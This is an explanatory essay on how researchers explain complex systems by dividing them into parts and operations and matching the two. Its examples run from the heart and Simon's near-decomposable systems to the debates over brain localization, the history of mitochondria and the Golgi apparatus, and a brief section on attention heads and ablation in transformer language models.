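# Splitting a complex system into parts and into operations, and fitting the two together

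## What are the two ways of taking a system apart?

Researchers usually explain how a complex system behaves by taking it apart, physically or conceptually, in two ways. Structural decomposition divides the system into parts, such as the chambers and valves of a heart, the organelles of a cell or the regions of a brain. Functional decomposition divides what the system does into simpler operations, such as contracting, splitting a sugar molecule or holding a word in memory. The explanation is complete when researchers have matched the operations to the parts that perform them and shown that the whole arrangement produces the behaviour they set out to explain. Biologists have long worked this way. More recently, researchers have tried it on trained neural networks, where the parts are numbers in a computer and nobody designed the operations.

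Much of the vocabulary comes from philosophers of science interested in biology. For much of the twentieth century, philosophers held that explaining an event meant deriving it from a general law. In *Explanation* (2005), Bechtel and Abrahamsen objected that biologists rarely do this. They searched the titles of journal articles and found 302 that contained both "mechanism" and "protein synthesis", but none that contained both "law" and "protein synthesis".

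The *phenomenon* is the behaviour of the whole system that someone wants to explain. A *part* is a component that one can identify by its location, material, boundaries or connections. An *operation* is something done inside the system that contributes to the phenomenon. *Organisation* is the arrangement of the parts in space and of the operations in time, including which of them affect which. A *mechanism* consists of parts and operations organised so that together they produce the phenomenon. This is close to the minimal definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), which leaves out two conditions that some earlier authors had imposed, that a mechanism work regularly and that it serve some end.

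Every mechanism is a mechanism for some phenomenon, and what belongs to the mechanism depends on which phenomenon we are explaining. For example, the heart pumps blood and also makes a double thump that a doctor can hear. The chest wall is part of the explanation of what the doctor hears, because it carries the sound, but it is not part of the explanation of the pumping.

### The heart

Bechtel and Abrahamsen use the heart as their first illustration. Its main parts are four chambers and four valves. The right atrium opens into the right ventricle through the tricuspid valve, and the left atrium opens into the left ventricle through the mitral valve. Blood leaves the right ventricle for the lungs through the pulmonary valve, and leaves the left ventricle for the rest of the body through the aortic valve.

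The heart has only a few operations. Its chambers contract and relax, and its valves block backflow. Bechtel and Abrahamsen add that an operation usually involves an active part, which starts it or keeps it going, and a passive part, which the operation changes. When a ventricle contracts, it is the active part, and the blood it moves is the passive part.

In one beat, the atria contract together and push blood through the open tricuspid and mitral valves into the ventricles. Then both ventricles contract. The rising pressure shuts the tricuspid and mitral valves, so blood cannot return to the atria. It also opens the pulmonary and aortic valves, through which blood leaves the heart. As the ventricles relax, the pulmonary and aortic valves close and the chambers fill again. A pacemaker, a patch of tissue in the wall of the right atrium, sets the timing.

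The organisation explains as much here as the parts and operations do. If a surgeon kept every part of the heart but reversed the aortic valve, the left ventricle would still contract and the valve would still block flow in one direction, but the body would get no blood. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the philosopher William Wimsatt's contrast between mechanisms and mere aggregates. Swapping two grains in a sandpile doesn't change the pile's weight, but the parts of a mantle clock can't be swapped in this way because each part's contribution depends on where it sits and when it moves.

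### Which pieces count as parts

Structural decomposition aims to divide a system into *working parts*, which are parts that perform an operation used in the explanation. Most ways of cutting up a heart don't produce working parts. Bechtel and Abrahamsen borrow an example from the philosopher Carl Craver, who points out that one could dice any system into cubes. A one-centimetre cube of heart might hold a strip of ventricle wall, half a valve flap and some blood. The cubes together contain everything in the heart, and an anatomist could accurately record the position and make-up of each. But no cube has the job of blocking backflow or emptying a chamber, so a catalogue of cubes would not help explain why blood moves one way.

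Although only an operation can make a piece a working part, Bechtel and Abrahamsen think an anatomist can do structural decomposition without knowing the operations first. The anatomist may have other grounds for judging that a structure is probably a distinct working part, or may propose a division just to get started and redraw it later. A valve flap, for example, is thin, tough and attached along one edge, so it looks like a unit even to someone who has no idea what it is for. Judging it to be a working part assumes an operation that nobody has yet identified, and that assumption can be wrong.

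Philosophers disagree about how strict the criteria for being a part should be. Stuart Glennan proposed in 1996 that it should be possible in principle to take a part out of the mechanism and study its properties in another context. Heart valves meet this requirement, since surgeons transplant them, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that it may be too strong for the short-lived parts of some biochemical mechanisms. Other philosophers count anything that makes an intelligible contribution to the phenomenon as a part. On their view, we have to identify the operations before the parts, so a purely structural decomposition could only be provisional.

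Craver also proposed a test for telling components from irrelevant parts. If changing the part changes the behaviour of the whole, and changing the behaviour of the whole changes the part, there is good reason to call the part a component. The left ventricle qualifies because a drug that weakens its contraction lowers the heart's output, and making someone run raises the output and the force of the contraction with it. Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter replied in 2016 that the test is incoherent. A whole consists of its parts, so nobody can intervene on the whole without also intervening on some of the parts, and the two experiments are never properly separate. The debate continues in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025), which returns to Craver's demand that a good explanation describe "all and only" the relevant components. The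 dispute makes no difference to how people understand heart valves, but it matters more in systems whose working parts are not visible.

### Dividing what the system does

Functional decomposition means starting from the behaviour of the whole system and working out which simpler operations, in which order, would produce it. An engineer who had never seen a heart could reason that a pump driving fluid round a circuit in pulses needs something to squeeze the fluid and something to stop it flowing back. In biochemistry the operations are usually changes to a substance, such as oxidising it or removing water from it. The decomposition lists what goes into each step and what comes out, but not the enzyme, the part that brings the reaction about. In the study of information processing, the operations move or alter representations instead of substances.

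*Discovering Complexity* (Bechtel and Richardson, 1993), the book that did most to spread these ideas, treats both kinds of decomposition as heuristics, shortcuts that make a hard problem manageable but sometimes give the wrong answer. A researcher can physically isolate components and then find out what each does, or guess at a set of operations and then look for the components responsible. Ylikoski, in *The heuristic of decomposition and localization*, links the first route, which is bottom-up, to structural decomposition and the second, which is top-down, to functional decomposition.

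A guessed list of operations can account for everything that enters and leaves a system and still misdescribe what happens in between. In 1842 the chemist Justus Liebig published a complete scheme of the chemical changes that food undergoes in an animal, working only from the composition of food and waste products. Since food is chemically more complex than waste, he assumed that animals only break food down to release energy. The scheme fit his data but was wrong. As Bechtel and Richardson recount, the physiologist Claude Bernard later showed that animals also build up substances.

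The word "function" can be confusing here because it can mean either a role or a mapping. In the philosopher Robert Cummins's 1975 account, as summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a part's function is the role it plays in contributing to a capacity of the system that contains it. For example, a valve's function is to block backflow. In mathematics, a function is a mapping that assigns one output to each input, as squaring assigns 9 to 3. The vision scientist David Marr meant the mathematical sense when he separated the function a system computes from the procedure and hardware it uses to compute it. From here on, this report uses "operation" for the role and "function" on its own for the mapping. It keeps the established term "functional decomposition", even though that method yields a list of operations.

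### A transformer as the second example

The two senses are especially easy to confuse in an artificial neural network, because the whole network is a function in the mathematical sense and so is every piece of it. A transformer language model, the type of network behind most current chatbots, takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each word that might come next. (Strictly, it works on tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words.)

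The model first turns each word into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. It then passes the row of vectors through a stack of layers, and each layer changes them in two steps. In the first step, *attention heads* move information between positions in the text. For the word at position i, a head computes a share a(i, j) for every position j up to and including i. The shares are never negative and they add up to 1. Leaving aside some rescaling, the head then adds this sum to the vector at position i:

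Σⱼ a(i, j) · M x(j)

Here x(j) is the vector at position j and M is a grid of numbers belonging to that head. If one share is close to 1, the head has in effect copied information from one position to another. In the second step, the layer's *neurons* work on each position separately. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, applies a simple function that pushes most negative values towards zero, and adds a fixed vector multiplied by the result. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next word.

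The network's *weights*, which include M, are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every text. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes for a given input, namely the vectors, the shares and the neurons' outputs. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and about 124 million weights.

Layers, heads, neurons, weights and activations are all candidate parts. A researcher with the model's files can read every number in them, which is more complete access than any anatomist has had. But these candidates may not be working parts. As with Craver's cubes, a researcher could pick an arbitrary piece of the network, such as half of one head together with the first five hundred neurons of some layer, and record exactly which outputs it gives for which inputs. The piece would compute a function, as everything in the network does, but it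 might not perform any operation that helps explain anything.

For a candidate operation, take a small phenomenon. Give a model a text in which a made-up name, Ada Brindlewick, appears once, and break the text off after a later "Ada". Such models tend to put a high probability on "Brindlewick", which they cannot have learned in training. One can decompose this feat without opening any model:

1. Copy the previous word: at each position, store the word that stands just before it. The position of "Brindlewick" now carries a note of "Ada".
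2. At the end of the text, find a position whose note matches the current word.
3. Predict the word at that position.

An attention head could copy the previous word if its share were close to 1 for j = i − 1 and close to 0 everywhere else. But a different procedure, which finds the earlier "Ada" and steps one place forward, would give the same prediction without copying the previous word. The behaviour alone does not show which list of operations is right.

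### Localization and ablation

*Localization* assigns an operation to the part or parts that perform it. "The valves block backflow" is a localization, and so is "this head copies the previous word". Ylikoski stresses that such a claim is a hypothesis, which may fail. Bechtel and Richardson allow that a unit with a single operation may be spread through the system, but they require a commitment to the reality of the operations, which means that something in the system has to perform each one. A model that merely reproduces the right behaviour does not meet that requirement. When someone finds a part and an operation independently and then links them, Bechtel and Abrahamsen count the link as evidence that both belong to the mechanism. They count a persistent failure to link them as a reason to doubt one or the other.

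A common way to look for such links is *ablation*, which means removing or silencing a component to see what changes. It became famous in nineteenth-century physiology, and biochemists follow the same logic when they poison one step in a chain of reactions. In a transformer, a researcher can set the output of one head to zero, or to its average value over many texts, and run the same text again. If the probability of "Brindlewick" falls, the head affected the prediction. Unlike surgical removal, this change can be reversed exactly.

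Damaging the mitral valve and disabling the pacemaker both reduce the amount of blood that reaches the body, although the valve blocks backflow and the pacemaker keeps time. The drop in output alone therefore doesn't show what either component does. Bechtel and Richardson warn against inferring an operation directly from a deficit, since the investigator still has to work out what the component contributes when the system is working normally.

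Either decomposition can proceed without the other. Liebig listed operations without looking inside the animal, and microscopists described the inner folds of mitochondria several years before anyone recognised what the folds contributed to cell respiration. Both approaches also assume that components interact weakly enough to be studied one at a time, a condition called near-decomposability, and Bechtel and Richardson concede that one learns only afterwards how far this was true. Silberstein and Chemero, in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, argue that neuroscience already contains explanations in which decomposition and localization both fail. Neither a transformer's files, which specify every head and neuron, nor the three steps for completing a name show which heads perform which steps. One head might take part in several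 steps, several heads might share one step, or the network might complete the name by a procedure that nobody has written down, in which case the listed steps would not fit the parts.

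## When can a system be split into parts at all?

Anyone who studies one component by itself assumes that they can ignore its neighbours for the time being. This assumption is reasonable when the system is nearly decomposable, meaning that the parts within each subsystem interact strongly, while the subsystems interact only weakly, though not negligibly, with one another. The standard account of near-decomposability comes from Herbert Simon, who used the term in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) and had worked out the theory with Albert Ando a year earlier.

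Simon concluded that, over short times, each subsystem behaves almost as if the others did not exist. Over long times, the others do affect it, but only through an aggregate quantity such as their average, so their internal details don't matter.

### Heat in two rooms

Simon gives the example of a building that loses no heat to the outside. The walls between its rooms insulate well, but the partitions that divide each room into cubicles insulate poorly. Suppose every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After several hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature is even throughout the building. Once the cubicles within each room have evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to track the remaining changes.

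The smallest version has two rooms with two cells each. Let a₁ and a₂ be the temperatures in room A, and b₁ and b₂ those in room B. The coupling between two cells measures how fast heat flows between them for each degree of difference. It is 1 inside a room and ε between every pair of cells in different rooms. The first cell then changes temperature at the rate

da₁/dt = (a₂ − a₁) + ε(b₁ − a₁) + ε(b₂ − a₁)

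and the other three cells follow the same pattern. If we subtract the equation for a₂ from the equation for a₁, room B drops out:

d(a₁ − a₂)/dt = −(2 + 2ε)(a₁ − a₂)

If we average over each room instead, and write A and B for the two averages, we get

d(A − B)/dt = −4ε(A − B)

With ε = 0.01, differences within a room decay at rate 2.02 and the difference between the rooms decays at rate 0.04, about fifty times more slowly.

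A room in a building can safely be studied alone only for a limited time. Suppose room A starts with cells at 30 and 10 degrees, and room B with cells at 20 and 0. At time 2, the cells in each room differ by only about 0.35 degrees, while the room averages still differ by 9.2 degrees, down from 10. Ignoring room B, we would predict an average of 20 degrees in room A, close to the true 19.6. By time 100, the same prediction would be wrong by almost 5 degrees, because the whole building would be close to 15.

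The example also illustrates Simon's second consequence. Room B enters the equation for a₁ only through the sum b₁ + b₂, so room A would warm or cool in the same way if both cells of room B were at 10 degrees. This is exact here because every pair of cells in different rooms has the same coupling. In Simon's building, where a cubicle touches only some of the cubicles next door, it is approximate, and becomes accurate once the temperature within each room has evened out.

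Raising the coupling between the rooms brings the two rates together:

| Coupling between rooms (ε) | Decay rate within a room | Decay rate between rooms | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.02 | 0.04 | 50.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

At a coupling of 0.5, the room averages differ by only about 0.7 degrees by the time the cells in a room are within 0.35 degrees of each other, so there is never a time when each room is even inside and clearly different from the other. At a coupling of 1, the wall makes no difference, and any other pairing of the four cells would work as well as the rooms. The mathematics gives no exact point at which the system stops being nearly decomposable. As Simon said, that depends on how good an approximation one insists on.

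### The two watchmakers

Simon conceded that nearly decomposable systems make up a vanishingly small share of all conceivable systems, but he believed they were common in nature. Covalent bonds, which hold the atoms of a molecule together, have energies of roughly 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, against about 10 for the hydrogen bonds that often link one molecule to another. A cut-off just below the strength of a covalent bond therefore divides matter into molecules. He noted exceptions. In an economy, consumption has strong links to most other sectors. Nerve cells, like telephone wires, allow strong and specific interactions over long distances, so parts of a brain that lie close together do not always belong to the same subsystem.

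Simon used a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, to explain why evolution should favour such systems. Both make watches of about 1,000 parts and often have to stop to answer the phone. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, so when he is interrupted he loses only his work on the current subassembly.

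Suppose each man has a one in a hundred chance of being interrupted whenever he adds a part. Tempus completes a watch in about 44 of every million attempts and loses about 100 parts' worth of work at each interruption. Hora needs 111 assemblies per watch, but he succeeds nine times in ten and loses only about five parts' worth of work when he fails. Simon calculated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch. He counted each of Hora's attempts as five parts' work, although a finished subassembly takes ten. Correcting this roughly halves the ratio but doesn't affect the argument. Complex things therefore arise much faster when there are stable intermediate forms, and Simon concluded that the complex systems we find in nature will mostly be built of subsystems within subsystems.

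Simon called the assumptions unrealistic and said nobody should take the number seriously. *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence* discusses a common objection, that watches don't reproduce and evolution doesn't assemble organisms one component at a time. Povich and Craver reply that this misses Simon's point, which is about stability. If a system's components are largely independent, one can be damaged or repaired without disrupting the rest, so we should expect systems that survive random shocks to be built this way.

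Even so, the story supports less than researchers need. Hora's subassemblies hold together on the bench, but they may still interact strongly inside a running watch. Evolution also has a long time to adjust an organism's parts to one another. And even if complex systems tend to be nearly decomposable, a neuroscientist can't infer from this that the interactions that matter for, say, remembering a face are weak across the boundaries they have drawn. Simon also worried that complex systems without this structure may largely escape our observation and understanding, in which case the examples we know best are a biased sample.

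### From aggregates to integrated systems

Weak interaction is different from the lack of organisation that Wimsatt had in mind when he contrasted aggregates with mechanisms. A property is aggregative if it is a sum over the parts, so adding or removing parts changes it proportionally and rearranging them doesn't change it. The same system can have aggregative properties and others that depend on organisation. In the heat example, total heat is aggregative, but the time the building takes to even out is not. Swapping the 10-degree cell of room A with the 20-degree cell of room B leaves the total heat the same but changes the room averages to 25 and 5. This doubles the slowly decaying difference between the rooms, so the building takes longer to even out.

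Bechtel and Richardson ranked systems by how much each component's behaviour depends on the others. At one end are systems in which each component's behaviour depends only on its own make-up. In nearly decomposable systems, the components interact, but a researcher can still find out what each does by studying it alone, and can account for their organisation afterwards. A heart valve, for example, blocks backflow on a laboratory bench as well as in a chest. At the other end are integrated systems, where what a component does depends on what the others are doing at that moment. Studying such a component alone can give a wrong account of what it does within the system.

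Bechtel and Richardson put connectionist networks near this far end. These were the artificial neural networks of the 1980s, in which every unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on a result. Since all the units follow the same rule, networks differ in their pattern of connection weights. A network might learn to produce the past tense of English verbs without any unit dedicated to recognising irregular verbs. Bechtel and Richardson still called such a network a mechanism, because its parts and their organisation produce the behaviour, but they gave up the claim that particular parts perform steps of the task. Povich and Craver likewise accept that a regular network of simple nodes can be a mechanism with no nearly decomposable structure between the single node and the whole. Researchers can measure whether a particular trained network has such structure.

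### The case against decomposition

Opponents of decomposition have argued most forcefully against applying it to the brain. *Emergence in the brain, Part I* (2023), a post on a philosophy blog, describes most of neuroscience as resting on Simon's assumption. Researchers who study brain damage or scan people with functional MRI proceed as if each region interacted only weakly with anything outside it.

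Silberstein and Chemero define mechanistic explanation by decomposition and localization. They base their argument on models in systems neuroscience. They think the explanation in these models comes from the pattern of connections across a whole network and from how its activity changes over time. They apply this to cognitive capacities, and to schizophrenia and autism considered as disorders of connectivity.

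In *Getting over Atomism*, Burnston (2019) rejects their conclusion but describes a similar argument by the philosopher Charles Rathkopf that makes the idea easier to grasp. A network is "small-world" if two points are, on average, only a few links apart and points linked to the same third point tend to be linked to each other. Modellers have used this property to explain how fast a disease spreads through a population. The explanation depends on who meets whom, but it assigns no special job to any person. Rathkopf thinks large interacting systems in general call for explanations of this kind.

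In a sequel to their paper, Silberstein and Chemero attribute the failure to organisms themselves, rather than to models that leave out what the parts do. They argue that what a part does in an organism depends on its context, and that the state of the whole constrains the parts. They say mechanists can either admit that many biological systems have no full mechanistic explanation or stop defining mechanistic explanation by decomposition and localization. They think the second option would leave little to distinguish a mechanistic explanation from any other account of causes.

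An older objection comes from the philosopher Tim van Gelder. In *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (1998), he opposed the dominant view that cognitive agents are digital computers and proposed that they are dynamical systems, whose quantities change together as differential equations describe. His best-known example, which he introduced in 1995, is James Watt's governor, a device that keeps a steam engine at constant speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage narrows the valve that lets in steam. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

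Van Gelder compared this with an imaginary governor that runs like a computer program. It measures the speed, compares it with a target, calculates a correction, moves the valve and starts again. That list is a functional decomposition of the task, and in his view Watt's device does the same job without performing those steps. If θ is the angle between the arms and the spindle, and ω is the engine's speed, then

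d²θ/dt² = (nω)² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

where n depends on the gearing, g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arms and r reflects friction. The engine's speed in turn depends on θ, because the arms set the valve. Each quantity is always changing the other. With Robert Port, van Gelder described a cognitive system in the same terms, as "a structure of mutually and simultaneously influencing change". Bechtel, who quotes the passage in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, replied that the governor is a poor example of control without representations, because the angle of the arms stands in for the engine's speed.

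The governor is easy to take apart, whoever is right about representations. The equation above describes the arms as a separate part, with the engine's speed as an input. An engineer could mount the spindle on a bench, turn it at a steady speed and check that the arms settle where cos θ = g/(l n²ω²), provided the speed is high enough to lift them. The linkage and the valve also have their own operations. Van Gelder's example undermines, however, the assumption that operations take place one after another. To work out the engine's behaviour from its parts, one has to solve the equations for θ and ω together.

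### Replies, and operations that depend on context

Mechanists reply that localization is only a heuristic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that a mechanism's components can be spread out and can violate our intuitions about where one object ends and another begins. On this view, neurons scattered across three lobes of the brain still form a part if they do something together. The entry's minimal definition also omits James Woodward's proposed condition that one should be able to intervene on one causal relation in a mechanism without disturbing the others. Without this condition, the definition allows a mechanism to be nearly decomposable to any degree.

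This takes the second option that Silberstein and Chemero offered, so it faces their complaint that the notion of a mechanism has become too broad. In response, the entry lists things that are not mechanisms, including correlations, jigsaw puzzles and mathematical proofs. The list shows that the word still excludes something, but it doesn't help with the kind of case in dispute, a model of the whole brain that has many interacting parts and assigns no operation to any of them.

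Burnston agrees with the critics that decomposition is the core of mechanistic explanation, but argues that they have attacked only one version of it, which he calls atomism. Atomists hold that researchers can say what a part does with little reference to the rest of the system, and should explain the whole from these fixed contributions. Burnston thinks atomism is false for the brain. The visual area MT, for instance, carries information about depth as well as motion. His weaker alternative, contextualism, requires only that researchers can say what a part is doing within a given context, and that different parts differ in how their operations change from one context to the next.

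Burnston's evidence includes an experiment by Ryan Canolty and colleagues, who recorded from cells in the motor cortex of monkeys as they either reached for a target with an arm or moved a computer cursor through an electrode implanted over the same cells. The researchers compared each cell's firing with the beta rhythm, a slow rise and fall in the electrical activity of the surrounding tissue. A cell's firing followed the rhythm differently in the two tasks, and each pattern came back whenever the monkey returned to that task. Burnston concludes that the same cells do two different things in two contexts. The result does show an orderly change, but "moving the arm" and "moving the cursor" are names for the tasks and don't specify what operation the cells contribute to either one.

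Another of his cases bears on Rathkopf's argument because the researchers used the network measures that Rathkopf thinks replace decomposition. People drove a passenger between shops in a virtual town, then answered questions about which shops were close together or in what order they had visited them. For both kinds of question, activity in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, rose and fell in step with activity in parietal and prefrontal areas. The shared rhythm ran at 1 to 4 cycles per second for distance questions and 7 to 10 for order questions. By measures such as the share of shortest paths that run through a region, the medial temporal lobe was the most central region in both cases. Parietal areas were more central for distance questions, and prefrontal areas for order questions. The researchers proposed that the medial temporal lobe coordinates the slow rhythm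 while areas of the cortex reactivate the particular memories. So a description of the whole network led them to a hypothesis about what its parts do, which counts against treating the two kinds of explanation as rivals.

It remains a hypothesis, and Burnston acknowledges that most of the studies he relies on are correlational, though he cites a few interventions. In one, researchers used light to disrupt the synchrony between the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex in mice, and the mice became worse at forming memories. This suggests that the synchrony is a cause of memory formation, but it doesn't show what each region does.

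### What would count as failure

If researchers answered every failed prediction by announcing a new context, no finding could count against contextualism. To prevent this, Burnston asks which changes of context alter an operation and which do not. For example, area MT signals depth whether an object is moving or still, so we can predict that it will also do so for a new object at a new speed, and that prediction could fail.

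Burnston also accepts a worry, raised by Andreas Hüttemann and Alan Love, that to say what a part is doing, one may have to include the parts that influence it, then whatever influenced those, and so on without end. He replies that the brain may have natural stopping points, such as moments when the beta rhythm is weak and the tissue is ready for a new task, but he admits that these proposals need more work. If researchers repeatedly looked for such points without finding them, and if they could infer nothing about a region in one setting from what they had learned about it in another, decomposition would have failed for that system. The system would resemble the four cells with a coupling of 1, where no grouping is better than any other.

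As Burnston notes, the critics accept that decomposition may work for some systems, and perhaps for some behaviours of a system but not others, so a success with one task doesn't refute them. They would be wrong about a disputed case if researchers assigned different operations to different parts, and disabling one part then disturbed the behaviour in the specific way expected from its assigned operation. A modeller could also test a network explanation in a simulation by keeping the pattern of connections but swapping the regions within it. If the pattern alone explains the behaviour, the simulated behaviour should stay the same. If it breaks down, the explanation must also include what the individual regions do.

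## Why do different fields propose the two, and how are they brought together?

In the early twentieth century, most scientists who worked on cells studied either what a cell contains or what happens inside it. Cytologists could see organelles, the small bodies inside a cell, under the microscope, but had little evidence of what an organelle did beyond its shape and the dyes it took up. Biochemists ground cells up and identified the reactions in the resulting liquid, but the grinding destroyed the structures in which those reactions normally happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Cell Biology* (2019) traces the division of labour to these techniques, which gave cytologists access only to the parts and biochemists only to the operations.

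Each group also pictured the cell in a way that suited its own method. In 1897 the chemist Eduard Buchner destroyed the cells in a batch of yeast and added sugar to the extract to preserve it. The extract began to bubble because it was fermenting without living cells. Most biochemists came to treat the cell as a bag of chemicals, while cytologists tended to think of it as a factory with separate machines. Journals could reinforce the separation. In 1953 *The Journal of Experimental Medicine* rejected an electron-microscope study of cilia, the tiny beating hairs on some cells, partly because its editors did not want papers that described structure. Keith Porter, who co-wrote the study, recalls this with Stanley Bennett in Gall, Porter and Siekevitz's *Discovery in Cell Biology* (1981). Such rejections helped persuade Porter and Bennett to start what became *The Journal of Cell Biology*.

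Bechtel and Abrahamsen think the two decompositions usually come from different fields, such as psychology and neuroscience in the study of the mind, and that researchers fit them together later. This is sometimes easy once both exist, but often researchers go through a period of "coevolution", in which they repeatedly change both decompositions to make them more compatible. One of Bechtel and Abrahamsen's main examples is cell respiration, the process by which cells capture the energy in food.

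### The reactions and the organelle

For about a hundred years, researchers thought they were explaining animal heat, which they assumed powered an animal's other activities. In 1929 chemists identified ATP, a molecule that releases a lot of energy when it reacts with water. Heat turned out to be a waste product, and researchers redirected much of the older work toward explaining how cells make ATP.

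The functional decomposition that biochemists arrived at has four main operations:

1. Glycolysis splits glucose, which has six carbon atoms, into two molecules of pyruvate, which have three each. It needs no oxygen and yields two molecules of ATP.
2. Pyruvate loses a carbon atom as carbon dioxide, and the remaining two-carbon fragment enters the Krebs cycle by joining a four-carbon compound. Further reactions remove two carbon atoms as carbon dioxide and restore the four-carbon compound, which can then take up another fragment. Carrier molecules collect electrons along the way.
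3. In electron transport, the electrons pass along a chain of proteins to oxygen, which combines with hydrogen to form water.
4. In oxidative phosphorylation, the cell uses the energy released by electron transport to add phosphate to a molecule called ADP, which turns it into ATP.

David Keilin described some of the proteins in the electron chain in 1925, and Hans Krebs formulated his cycle in 1937. In 1939 Belitser and Tsybakova found that minced muscle made at least two molecules of ATP for each atom of oxygen it consumed, and in 1943 Severo Ochoa put the figure at about three. These results suggested that the electron chain was driving the fourth operation, the production of ATP, but nobody knew how.

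Cytologists had been looking at the organelle responsible since the nineteenth century. Richard Altmann recognised in 1890 that it occurs in cells of every kind, and Carl Benda later named it the mitochondrion. Around 1900 Leonor Michaelis found that Janus Green B, a dye that responds to oxidation, stains mitochondria in living cells. It is unclear whether he inferred from this that mitochondria take part in oxidation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits him with proposing it, but Lars Ernster and Gottfried Schatz, in their chapter on mitochondria in *Discovery in Cell Biology*, find it remarkable that he did not make the connection. In 1912 Kingsbury proposed that mitochondria were involved in respiration, while others thought they carried genes. All of them were guessing from what they saw under the microscope, and in 1924 Edmund Cowdry wrote that the field would have to wait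 for "the slow development of direct, quantitative cellular chemistry".

Biochemists, meanwhile, were working with mitochondria without recognising them. In 1913 Otto Warburg reported that respiration in extracts of guinea-pig liver was linked to particles, and suggested that the particles merely provided a large surface for the reactions, as charcoal would. Keilin and Hartree, who used particles from heart muscle, thought the structure might instead determine which members of the respiratory chain could reach one another. According to Ernster and Schatz, nobody recognised until 1953 that the heart-muscle particles came from mitochondria.

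### Putting the reactions in their places

Cell fractionation was the technique that connected the two bodies of work. Researchers break cells open gently and spin the mixture in a centrifuge at increasing speeds, so that the heavier contents settle first. From the late 1930s Albert Claude developed a procedure that gave four fractions: nuclei and debris, large particles that included the mitochondria, much smaller particles he called microsomes, and a liquid containing whatever had not settled. A biochemist could then test each fraction for a particular enzyme.

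Finding an enzyme in a fraction doesn't show that it belongs to the organelle there, since it could have leaked from elsewhere. Claude therefore insisted on measuring how much of the cell's total supply of the enzyme a fraction contained, and how concentrated it was. If a fraction has a fifth of the cell's protein but four fifths of an enzyme, the enzyme is four times as concentrated there as in the whole cell, and leakage is an unlikely explanation.

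In 1946 Hogeboom, Claude and Hotchkiss concluded that, in rat liver, two sets of respiratory enzymes were found only in the mitochondria. Some doubt remained about the mitochondrial fraction, because its particles were round instead of elongated and did not take up Janus Green B. Better methods soon produced well-preserved mitochondria, and by 1951 several groups had shown that mitochondria contained the enzymes of the Krebs cycle and oxidative phosphorylation.

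Electron microscopes became useful for this work at about the same time. In the early 1950s George Palade and Fritiof Sjöstrand published the first detailed images of the mitochondrion's interior. Palade described an inner membrane folded into the central space, or matrix, and called the folds cristae. Biochemists broke mitochondria up, tested the pieces, and found that the electron chain was attached to this membrane. In the resulting scheme, as Bechtel and Abrahamsen present it, glycolysis takes place in the cytoplasm outside the mitochondrion, the Krebs cycle in the matrix, and electron transport and oxidative phosphorylation in the cristae. This scheme is slightly too neat, since one Krebs cycle enzyme is embedded in the inner membrane and also feeds electrons into the chain.

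The best match between a part and an operation came a little later. In 1960 biochemists isolated an enzyme from mitochondria that was needed for oxidative phosphorylation, although on its own it broke ATP down. In 1962 Humberto Fernández-Morán reported small knobs on the cristae. Yasuo Kagawa and Efraim Racker showed in 1966 that the knobs were the enzyme. When they stripped it from the membrane the knobs disappeared, and when they put it back the knobs returned. The match was convincing because the biochemists had not seen the knobs when they isolated the enzyme, and Fernández-Morán did not know that the knobs he found made ATP.

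### The Golgi apparatus

Sometimes the operation came first and led someone to look for a part. Christian de Duve was studying a liver enzyme when an experiment unexpectedly failed. He remembered Claude's diagrams of particles clumping in acid, and concluded that the enzyme was probably attached to some structure in the cell. This led him to the lysosome, an organelle that breaks down worn-out cell components.

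With the Golgi apparatus, the problem was to establish that a structure seen in stained cells also existed in living ones. Camillo Golgi described it in 1898, after treating nerve cells with a silver stain. Stains can create patterns of their own, and many cytologists suspected that the silver had created this one. In 1949 Palade and Claude produced similar-looking structures by adding osmium, another stain, to egg white, and argued that the Golgi apparatus was an artefact. Palade remained sceptical for about fifteen years, and people in his laboratory said they were not allowed to mention the Golgi apparatus.

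He changed his mind after his own group traced the route newly made proteins take out of the cell. They fed cells radioactive amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and used photographic film to locate the radioactivity at successive times. With electron microscopy, they could also see the structure the protein was passing through. Macmillan's *Classic Experiment 14-1* points out that the choice of cell mattered too. They used pancreatic cells that specialise in secretion; in most other cells, the signal from proteins that stay inside would have hidden the route. The secreted proteins passed through the Golgi apparatus, and this was the first operation anyone had assigned to it.

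For Bechtel and Abrahamsen, this shows that finding an operation can establish that a part exists. But finding the operation may not have been what persuaded everyone else. *Morphological determination of localization and function of Golgi proteins*, a review, dates acceptance of the Golgi apparatus to the 1950s, when electron microscopes showed that it was made of membranes. On that account, better images convinced most people that the structure existed before anyone knew what it did, and Palade was unusually stubborn.

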